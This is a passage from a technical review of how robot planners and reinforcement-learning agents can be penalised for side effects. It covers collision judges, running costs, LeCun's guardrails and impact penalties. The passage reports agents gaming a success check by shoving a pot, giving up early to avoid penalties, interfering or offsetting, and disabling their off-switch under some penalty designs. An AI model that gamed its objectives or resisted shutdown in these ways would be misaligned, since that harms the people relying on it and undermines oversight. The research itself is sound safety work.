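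They checked the judge's answers on 256 runs against the simulator's records. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always answering "no contact". It wrongly reported a contact in only 6 of the 148 runs without one, but it found just 60 of the 108 contacts. With eight frames, a brief touch can easily fall between two of them, and if everything is back in place by the next frame, the images show no sign of it. A collision rate from such a judge is therefore likely to be too low.

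Deng and colleagues needed the judge for training. Their method adds a bonus for clean execution to the reward for success, small enough that any success still gets a higher reward than any failure. Training with the judge's verdicts reduced collisions, but less than training with the simulator's contact data. They tried two measures from that data, the strongest single contact with a bystander object and the number of contacts. The choice matters because one hard blow is worse than thirty light touches by the first measure but better by the second.

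The paper also gives an example of what a check on the final state can miss. The robot had to lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the success check tested only whether the can ended up beside the pot. Some robots learned to shove the pot over to the can. Deng and colleagues measured how often a robot succeeded while moving the pot at least 10 centimetres. With an existing training method that does not take contact into account, the rate reached 20 percent in the worst of five training runs. With their own method, it never exceeded 1.3 percent. On a real arm, the robot trained with the existing method shoved the pot in 5 of 25 trials, while the robot trained with their method did so in none.

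A goal image of the whole scene would discourage this trick, because it shows the pot in its original place.

### Goal-image planners and the missing measurements

All these figures come from robots that follow written instructions or that learned one task. Most also come from simulation, which cannot fully capture real contacts, hardware delays or unpredictable people, as *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) notes of its own benchmark.

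Researchers usually test goal-image planners on four simulated tasks and score only success. The tasks are Push-T (the T-shaped block), Cube, Two-Room and Reacher, in which a jointed arm must reach a target. Measuring disturbance in these tasks would reveal little, because the scenes contain hardly anything besides what the robot has to move. The real-arm results for V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA also cover only success. Among tests that use a goal picture, the furniture benchmark of Chen, Wang and colleagues comes closest to measuring disturbance. Its simulator blocks every collision.

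The rates for instruction-following robots could be higher or lower than those for goal-image planners. Unlike an instruction about a bowl, a picture of the whole scene gives a planner at least some reason to leave the obstacle where it is. But the RoboPRO results suggest that robots avoid clutter mainly by imitating demonstrations that avoided it, and a planner that searches for its own movements has much less to imitate.

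The measures would transfer easily to tasks specified by goal images, since none of the simulator's counters depends on how the robot receives its task. Someone could use the last frame of a safe run in SafeLIBERO as the goal image, let a planner work towards it, and record the obstacle's net and peak displacement. A high net displacement would mean that the planner had left the obstacle visibly out of place compared with the goal image to make progress elsewhere. A high peak with a low net displacement would mean that the planner had moved the obstacle but it had ended up back in its place.

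## Costs charged along the way and costs charged at the end

Measuring a vase's peak displacement can show that a robot pushed it around, but only after the run. The measurement can affect which plan the robot chooses only if the planner's score includes it.

Goal-image planners predict, act, look again and replan. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos use the term for their own planner. Its general objective has two parts:

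$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_{t-1}, a_t, x_t) + V(x_T).$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state and $x_t$ is the state that the planner predicts after action $a_t$. The planner computes the running cost $\ell$ at every step of a plan and adds up the results. Engineers often choose the terminal cost $V$ to estimate the costs that will arise after the plan ends at step $T$.

A goal-image planner usually sets the running cost $\ell$ to zero, as in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), and uses the distance to the goal latent as $V$. A running cost for every centimetre the vase moves could give different scores to two plans that end in the same frame.

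### Keeping a running total

Any running cost can become a terminal cost if the state includes a running total. Let $c_t$ be the total cost after step $t$, with

$$c_0 = 0, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + \ell(x_{t-1}, a_t, x_t).$$

Now treat the pair $(x_t, c_t)$ as the state. After the last step $c_T$ equals the whole sum, so

$$J = c_T + V(x_T),$$

which depends only on the last pair. This technique, called state augmentation, also works for costs that are not sums. To penalise the vase's peak displacement, the extra number would be $m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, \lVert p_t - p_0 \rVert)$, where $p_t$ is the vase's position and $m_0 = 0$.

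A score on the final state can penalise anything that happened along the way if the final state contains a record of it. A photograph of the counter doesn't show what happened before it was taken. If one robot lifts the mug over the vase and another pushes the vase 30 centimetres and back, their total penalties along the way differ, but their last frames can be identical.

Some objects do show how much they have been used. A candle gets shorter as it burns, and a car's odometer shows how far the car has gone. The owner could put a small screen on the counter that displays the vase's total movement, and take the goal photograph while it reads zero. But someone would have to write the program that computes the total, which amounts to writing the running cost. The screen would also have little effect on the score. In the patch count used earlier, a screen that fills two patches adds at most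 2, whether it reads 1 centimetre or 1,000.

It is simpler for the planner to compute the total itself and add it to the distance from the goal image. With a sum, the planner can start again from zero each time it replans, because the costs so far are the same for every remaining plan and don't affect the ranking. If the planner uses the peak instead, it has to store the highest value so far. Once the vase has been 20 centimetres from its place, moving it anywhere within that distance adds nothing to the peak, but a planner with no record of the first push would count the movement as new.

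### Delay, effort and reach

The easiest running cost to add is each predicted frame's distance from the goal image. It needs no new information, but it mainly penalises delay. In an invented example, one plan carries a mug straight across the counter and topples a glass at the second step, while another goes around the glass and takes longer. The toppled glass adds 4 to the distance for every later frame.

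| Plan | Distance to the goal after steps 1 to 6 | Last frame only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, topples the glass | 30, 24, 14, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Around the glass | 35, 30, 25, 15, 5, 0 | 0 | 110 |

A planner that scores only the last frame picks the careful plan, but one that sums the cost over all six frames picks the plan that topples the glass. Summing does penalize toppling a glass and then setting it upright again, because the glass adds to the cost while it is lying down. But each extra step of a detour also adds to the cost, usually by more.

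Engineers also often penalise the size of each action, for instance by adding $\lambda \lVert a_t \rVert^2$ to the cost. This favours small movements and saves energy, but it adds only a small penalty for a slow push that slides the vase off the counter.

V-JEPA 2-AC instead sets a firm limit on how far the hand can move in each action, which works like a running cost that is zero for permitted movements and infinite for all others. The V-JEPA 2 paper describes the limit as an L1 ball of radius 0.075 and says it lets the hand move up to about 13 centimetres per action. But an L1 ball would cap the sum of the shifts along the three axes at 7.5 centimetres, so the hand could move no farther than that. The 13-centimetre figure fits a cap of 7.5 centimetres on each axis separately, since $7.5 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 13$.

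The developers imposed the limit because larger movements were unlike those in the training data, which would make the predictions less reliable. The limit also makes the robot look again more often, which may prevent some accidents. But the robot can still cause harm within the limit. Thirteen centimetres is enough to push a vase off the counter, and a much smaller movement can tip over a wine glass.

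### A learned cost for the whole path

Traj-LeWM, by Huang and colleagues, adds a learned running cost to LeWM, the small world model described earlier. For a path of latents $z_0, \dots, z_T$ towards a goal latent $z_g$, the cost $S$ is an average over the steps:

$$S = \frac{f_0 + f_1 + \dots + f_{T-1}}{T}, \qquad f_t = f(z_t,\; z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_g - z_t,\; \eta_t).$$

The small network $f$ receives the current latent, the change to the next latent, the remaining difference from the goal, and the fraction $\eta_t$ of the path already covered. It returns a nonnegative number. The planner multiplies the average of these numbers by a weight and adds the result to LeWM's usual distance at the end of the plan.

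Huang and colleagues trained the network on pairs of paths, so that it would give the better path of each pair a lower cost. The better path always came from a recorded expert run. The worse one came from one of three sources:

- the same run paired with the wrong goal
- the same run with random noise added to every latent except the first and last
- a run in which the planner, using only the distance at the end, had failed at the task.

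The resulting cost depends on the route. Huang and colleagues kept both ends of a path fixed and disturbed the latents in between, making 200 comparisons per task. The disturbed path had a higher cost than the undisturbed one in every comparison on three tasks and in 96 percent of comparisons on the fourth.

| Task | LeWM | Traj-LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96% | 99% |
| Cube | 74% | 88% |
| Reacher | 86% | 93% |
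| Two-Room | 87% | 94% |

Training on pairs of paths also changed the encoder, which accounted for part of the gain. When planning used the new encoder but still measured only the distance at the end, average success rose from 85.8 to 89 percent. Adding the path cost during planning raised it to 93.5 percent.

Both these figures and the training measure success, so a run that knocks over a glass but completes the task is not counted as a failure. The noisy examples teach the network to prefer orderly paths, but an orderly path can still sweep the arm through a row of glasses. Even if the network assigned a high cost to the step where the accident happens, averaging over five steps would count only a fifth of that cost.

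Huang and colleagues also ran 20 short movements on a real arm with each planner. Successes rose from 10 to 14, and collisions fell from four to two. The drop in collisions is encouraging but could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues call the real-arm results preliminary. The formula could account for damage, but someone would have to supply examples of it.

### Charging a robot for what it moves

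In 2021, tests of simulated household robots usually ignored what the robot hit on the way. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) shows a robot that carries a silver pot from the stove to the dining table, as instructed, but pushes a toaster and a coffee maker off the worktop. The test counted this as a success. The researchers set out to train a robot to complete such tasks without moving anything else.

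The robot drives around simulated kitchens in a program called ManipulaTHOR. It has to find an object, pick it up with a magnet on its arm, and take it to a given location within 200 actions. It receives depth images from its own camera and the position of its target, but no goal image. It learns by reinforcement learning and doesn't plan with a world model.

Let $d_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, which Ni and colleagues define as the distances of all objects from their starting positions, added up. The object the robot has to carry doesn't count. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

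$$\lambda (d_t - d_{t-1}).$$

The robot pays when an object moves away from its starting position and gets a refund when it moves back. Over a whole run without discounting, the penalties add up to

$$\lambda \big[(d_1 - d_0) + (d_2 - d_1) + \dots + (d_T - d_{T-1})\big] = \lambda (d_T - d_0) = \lambda d_T.$$

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and $d_0$ is zero by definition. Although the robot is penalized at every step, the total penalty depends only on where things are at the end.

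As an example, take a cup that the robot moves 20 centimetres and then puts back, with $\lambda = 1$ per centimetre:

| Step | Distance from start (cm) | Penalty of Ni and colleagues | Penalty for all movement | Increase in peak distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Ni and colleagues deliberately cancel the penalty when the robot puts an object back, because some tasks are impossible unless the robot can temporarily move something aside. Their best robots learned to move objects and put them back, and did so in about 5 percent of runs.

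The refund also gives the robot a reason to clean up after an accident. A penalty for all movement would discourage this, because if the robot had knocked the cup 20 centimetres aside, putting it back would add the same penalty again. A penalty on the peak would stay the same whether or not the robot put the cup back. A designer who wants the robot to be careful and to tidy up could combine a penalty on the peak with one on the final displacement.

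In training, Ni and colleagues did use discounting, which means that each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalties no longer cancel exactly. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t-1}) = \lambda \Big[\gamma^T d_T + (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^t d_t\Big].$$

The second term is a true running cost, but it is small, adding about 1 percent of the current displacement at each step. For the cup it comes to 0.4, the same as if the robot had left the cup 4 millimetres out of place.

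### What the penalty achieved

Ni and colleagues tested their robots in five new kitchens with objects the robots had not handled in training. They counted a run as disturbance-free if the final distances totalled less than about 1 centimetre. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Share of successes without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
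| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 58% |
| Penalty added later | 80.1% | 46.5% | 58% |

When trained with the penalty from the start, most robots learned to give up. Ni and colleagues trained 20 robots this way, in four variants, and 16 of them succeeded in fewer than 10 percent of runs. These 16 picked up the target object in 94 percent of runs, which earned them a bonus, and then ended the run about seven steps later. Stopping there let them avoid any penalty for knocking things over on the way to the destination.

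Ni and colleagues solved this by training the robot for 20 million steps without the penalty and then for another 25 million with it. When the penalty began, the robot could already do the task and only had to learn to do it more carefully. About the same share of successful runs were free of disturbance however the penalty was introduced, so the main benefit of waiting was that the robot still finished the task.

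A robot trained from scratch with a penalty doesn't always give up. In the OopsieVerse experiments described earlier, one learned to place a plate safely. A planner with a trained world model avoids this particular problem because it doesn't have to learn the task by trial and error. But it can still choose to stand still if the penalty for every useful movement is too high.

Even with the best method, about four in ten successful runs ended with something out of place. The robot's view was part of the difficulty. Ni and colleagues had noticed that their robots often couldn't see what they were about to hit, so they let the robots tilt the camera and rotate the arm. After training, the robots almost always began a run by looking down.

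### How much, how far ahead, and for what

A penalty needs a weight, which sets how much progress the robot will give up to avoid a given amount of harm. Suppose a careless plan ends at distance $D_A$ from the goal and causes harm $h$, while a careful one ends at distance $D_B$ and causes none. The planner picks the careful plan only if

$$\lambda h > D_B - D_A.$$

In the earlier example with the glass and the mug, the plan that toppled the glass left 4 patches wrong, and the plan that spared it left 12. A penalty above 8 for toppling the glass would protect it. But if the mug were half as far from the camera, it would fill four times as many patches. The plan that spared the glass would then leave 48 patches wrong, and the penalty would have to exceed 44. A penalty that protects the glass in one photograph can therefore fail in another, though the glass is worth the same in both.

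Ni and colleagues chose a weight of 15 by trying several values in kitchens set aside for this purpose. They warn that too large a weight can keep the robot from reaching its goal. They also tried a standard method that adjusts the weight automatically during training, aiming to reduce disturbance to zero. It did worse than adding the penalty later, with a success rate of 31 percent when the weight started at 1 and zero when it started at 15.

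A planner could instead reject any plan it predicts will cause damage. This removes the weight, but the designer then has to decide how much predicted risk is acceptable and what the robot should do when no plan passes. Stopping to ask for help would often be sensible, but not if the robot is holding a hot pan.

A running cost also covers only the steps that the planner predicts. If the robot puts the mug down half over the edge of the shelf, the plan may end before the mug falls, and the next plan may start too late to catch it. The problem is worse for a planner that looks only one action ahead, because several pushes that each look harmless can bring a vase to the edge.

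Looking further ahead helps only as long as the predictions remain accurate. Terver and colleagues explain that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, because each prediction builds on the last. A terminal cost could instead include an estimate of later harm, such as a penalty for objects near an edge, but someone would have to design that estimate or train a network to produce it. If the planner predicts only one frame for every five movements, a running cost can also miss a collision that leaves no trace in the next predicted frame.

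Ni and colleagues penalise each object's distance from its starting position. An egg that rolls 30 centimetres without breaking adds 30 to the total, but an egg that cracks in place adds nothing, and neither do spilled milk or a scorched worktop if no object moves. The simulator supplied every object's exact position, whereas a robot with a camera would have to use images to identify the objects and work out how far each had moved.

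### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed running costs as a general way to make AI systems safe. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, described a system that plans with a world model and two kinds of cost. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, and their designers fix them permanently. With $G_k$ for the guardrail costs, the objective is

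$$J = C_{\text{task}}(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_k G_k(x_t).$$

LeCun notes that this is the same as model-predictive control. He adds that a system could plan for the worst case instead of the average when it isn't sure what an action will do. This matters for fragile things, because a one in ten chance of breaking a vase may add little to the average cost. In systems that plan in broad outline and then in detail, guardrails would apply at every level.

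LeCun gave some examples in an August 2025 LinkedIn post. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* lists obedience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes the post's wording, which would allow systems to act only towards the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". This suggests something stricter than the formula, because enough progress on the task can outweigh a cost in a sum but not a strict condition.

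LeCun's design has the right structure for the kitchen, because a guardrail for the vase would apply while the robot is carrying the mug and not only in the last frame. But the goal-image planners he has helped develop, including V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWM, don't use such guardrails. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) still describes planning as choosing a target state and searching for actions that lead to it.

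### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that the hard part is deciding what to put into the guardrails. He is responding to LeCun's 2022 paper, which set out an earlier version of the design. In that version, the fixed costs form an "intrinsic cost module" that measures the system's discomfort. The module might respond to excessive force, heat or a low battery, and to signs of joy or pain in people nearby.

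Byrnes objects that nobody knows what code to write for the part about people, and he tries to fill in the details himself. Human raters could watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby are experiencing joy or pain. The designers could then train a network to predict the scores, freeze the network, and install it as a cost.

He thinks this would fail because a system could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they thank it constantly. The network would also have to judge situations unlike any the raters had scored. Byrnes expects the planner to make this worse, since it searches for low-cost plans, including those whose cost is low only because the network misjudges them.

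Byrnes is concerned with systems far more capable than a robot arm, but the last point also applies to the arm. Suppose a network estimates from each predicted frame whether the vase is whole, and it is wrong in one frame out of a thousand. V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 predictions for each movement in its speed test. If some of the plans it considers break the vase and the network fails to detect the break, those plans are not penalised and score better than they should, so the search tends to favour them.

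A commenter on the forum where Byrnes published his essay replied that the cost module would read the world model's latents, not raw images. Byrnes accepts that this might make errors in unfamiliar situations less severe, but says that people would then have to label numbers whose meaning they don't know. He also asks how a fixed cost could keep working if the latents change as the system learns. That last problem doesn't arise for V-JEPA 2-AC, whose encoder stays fixed while the robot is in use.

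A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes an "altruism controller" that would track how much a plan's appeal comes from concern for people and how much from aims such as saving power or gaining resources. The system would reconsider a plan for the day if it depended unusually heavily on those other aims. Further networks would check whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other fields. The reply concedes that the controller could fail and that people disagree about those standards.

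Byrnes answered that disagreement isn't the main obstacle. Even if only one person's opinion counted, he would still not know what code to write.

The objection is weaker against LeCun's simpler rules. To limit how hard a gripper squeezes, a robot needs a force sensor and a maximum force. The rule about the kitchen knife requires detecting the knife, the people and the speed of the arm, which is harder but still clearly defined. A guardrail for the vase is similar once somebody has thought to include one. But the owner of the kitchen wants the robot to leave alone everything that matters to them, including things they would never think to mention, and no sensor measures what matters to a person.

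## Impact penalties and the baseline they compare against

An impact penalty is meant to protect things that nobody thinks to mention. The penalty grows as the agent's effects move the world further from a baseline, a state that represents how things would be without those effects, so the designer doesn't have to list the vase, the carton and everything else of value. The approach relies on Amodei and colleagues' point that changes to a room people have arranged are more likely to do harm than good.

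Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the penalty a general form. An agent that takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and ends up in state $s_{t+1}$ receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the deviation from it, and $\beta$ is a weight. The weight has to separate necessary changes from careless ones. Walking around a vase costs only a little time, so a moderate penalty makes the agent take the detour. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the agent breaks them as long as the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

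Ni and colleagues used a penalty of this form for household robots, with the starting state as the baseline and the objects' total displacement as the deviation measure. Other baselines or deviation measures lead to quite different behaviour.

### Choosing the baseline

A robot can record the starting state in one photograph, but a kitchen changes even while the robot stands still. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which the agent moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nothing can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. This is interference, which means preventing changes that other people or natural processes would have made. A kitchen robot with the same baseline would have a reason to keep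 the milk away from a thirsty child. (An outdated goal image can have a similar effect.)

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, which is harmful when it undoes the effects the task was meant to have.

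With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the current state with the one that would have followed if it had done nothing at the last step only. It receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so, and putting the vase back doesn't reduce that penalty.

This baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The remedy is an inaction rollout. A model predicts what would follow from each of the two states if the agent did nothing more, and the penalty compares the two predictions.

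### Choosing the deviation measure

A plain distance penalty measures how much has changed. It can be as large for sliding a box across the floor as for wedging it in a corner, although only sliding it is easy to undo.

The other measures depend on what the agent can still bring about. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ when the agent follows the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

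$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the number of steps doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability of ever reaching the state.

The unreachability penalty, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase receives no extra penalty for breaking another 99. This is magnitude insensitivity, the third bad incentive that Krakovna and colleagues identify.

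Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all $M$ possible states $y_1, \dots, y_M$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; y_j) - R(s_t; y_j)\big).$$

Suppose two vases stand on the counter and $\gamma = 1$. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are four states. The robot can reach all four from the baseline, two after breaking one vase, and only one after breaking both. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two, whereas the unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases.

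A weakness of this penalty is that each additional broken vase adds less to it. The penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the first vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds only about 0.001.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for a goal the agent might have had:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

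Here $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of kind $r$ that the agent could still collect from state $s$. The choice of goals can matter as much as the formula. Suppose there is one function $V_r$ for each of $n$ vases, equal to 1 while that vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. The penalty for breaking $k$ vases is then $k/n$, so each vase counts equally.

The vertical bars mean that attainable utility penalises gains as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, chose this to discourage agents from disabling their off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch gains options, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. The disadvantage is that the measure also penalises improvements.

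### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and tested each combination in three small worlds. They trained agents by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs per combination. They scored the desired behaviour 1 and the undesired behaviour 0, and hid this score from the agent.

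| Bad incentive | Test | Score without a penalty | Combinations that scored about 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | Starting state with relative reachability or attainable utility |
| Offsetting | Vase on a belt | 0.98 | Inaction baseline with most measures |
| Magnitude insensitivity | Box in the way | 0 | Unreachability with any baseline |

In the third test, the agent has to push a box aside. The short route pushes the box into a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can still move it. Neither route allows an exact return to the starting state, so the unreachability measure gives both the maximum penalty.

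Unreachability with the starting-state baseline avoided interference, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant. The inaction baseline avoided offsetting when $\gamma$ was 1 and the penalty covered only losses. Lifting the vase off the belt then carried no penalty, because the agent could still put it back. The comparison did not include plain distance, but with the inaction baseline it would also reward offsetting, since a whole vase differs from a broken one.

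Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests, but with help that a household robot would lack. A perfect simulator computed what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden score to pick the best of eight weights.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility on five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated reward functions. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. With the stepwise baseline, the agents kept a crate out of a corner, avoided bumping into a person, left the off-switch alone, rescued a vase without putting it back, and let a pallet reach a person.

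Changing one design choice at a time brought the failures back. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty covered only losses, it disabled the off-switch.

In the crate test, five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that this works because the values of different goals rise and fall together. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, so it is likely to lower the value of some goals in a random sample.

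### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Disturbing one cell can set off changes across the board. The agent earns points for creating living cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells are irrelevant to the task, and the side-effect score measures how far the green patterns at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent.

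Wainwright and Eckersley first penalized every cell that differed from its starting state. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random. Agents with this penalty tended to interfere again by destroying the new patterns and even the spawners.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward function. In the standard setup:

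1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the images it collected trained an encoder that compressed each image to one number. That number served as the auxiliary reward.
2. For a million steps, a network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation.
3. For another 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the task while paying for changes in that amount, compared with doing nothing at that step. The weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

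The table compares this agent with one trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty. The last column describes an agent with a plain-distance penalty and a starting-state baseline.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Plain distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher | low side effects, less reward |
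| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The plain penalty prevented side effects well in the first three tasks because only the agent changed the board. It failed once the board also changed on its own. A kitchen counter with nobody else around is like the first three tasks, so comparing it with the first photograph may work tolerably until someone else comes in.

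The exact figures deserve some caution because Turner and colleagues tested their agents on the same levels they had trained them on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. In separate runs on the first task, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. Surprisingly, using four or eight auxiliary functions did worse than using one. With a large enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving.

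### Rewarding the agent for keeping other goals within reach

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the impact penalty closest to a goal-image planner. It argues that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards. For example, a robot that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it.

The agent therefore receives an extra reward for its ability to carry out an unknown next task, which is to reach some goal state $g_i$:

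$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach $g_i$ from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. This reward measures how close the agent remains to many goals other than the one a goal-image planner tries to reach.

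On its own, the reward encourages interference. When a child drinks the milk, every future task that needs a full carton becomes impossible, so the agent would do better to stop the child. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached its goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, then in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, the task is worth

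$$V_i = \gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}.$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and both agents could put flowers in the vase in 20 steps. That task is worth 0.82, or 0 if the real agent breaks the vase. A task that needs the milk is worth 0 once the reference agent has let the child drink it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the milk.

Krakovna and colleagues also define precisely when the agent has an incentive to interfere: when, without any reward for the current task, it could earn more extra reward than by following the baseline policy. They prove that the reference agent removes this incentive in deterministic worlds, where the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

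The comparison is harder when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person entering the room has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not prevent that accident, but it also should not break the vase in the other 90 percent of cases, so it has to compare its effects with what this particular person was going to do. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulator.

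One experiment compared the future-task method with an older one that rewards the agent only for being able to return to the starting state. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, picking up a coin was irreversible, so the agent with the older reward lost its bonus as soon as it picked one up. It caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no extra reward, while the future-task agent caused none.

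An exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, but a neural network that estimated the values reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04 per episode, and from 2 to 0.53 in the smaller puzzle. The network encoded the current state and the goal state separately and compared the two lists of numbers, much as a latent planner does. In the sushi test, adding the reference agent reduced the network-based agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

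### Objections

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI system driving a car on a highway stops acting, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues described a similar problem in a 2018 paper. On a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so with the stepwise baseline the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

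The 2020 paper replies that the baseline describes what happens by default and doesn't have to be safe. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it. This is a good answer to what counts as a side effect, but it doesn't prevent the coffee from being spilled.

For a robot arm, the effect of an impact penalty depends on when its do-nothing baseline begins. Doing nothing is safe before the robot has touched anything. But if the robot is halfway through pouring milk, holding still lets the milk keep flowing, so a baseline that starts then includes the spill, and the penalty doesn't count it as a side effect.

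The two sides also disagree about offsetting. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the task, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To stop the agent from undoing the task as well, they suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete.

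Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why continuing to reward the agent after it completes the task falls short. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for harmful states in which the task is complete. Many tasks have no distinct goal state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

Goal-image planning avoids the second problem because the picture defines a goal state. It already has the kind of reward Krakovna and colleagues suggest, since putting the mug back on the counter would increase the distance from the picture. The first problem remains because a close match can still outweigh the penalty for a broken vase.

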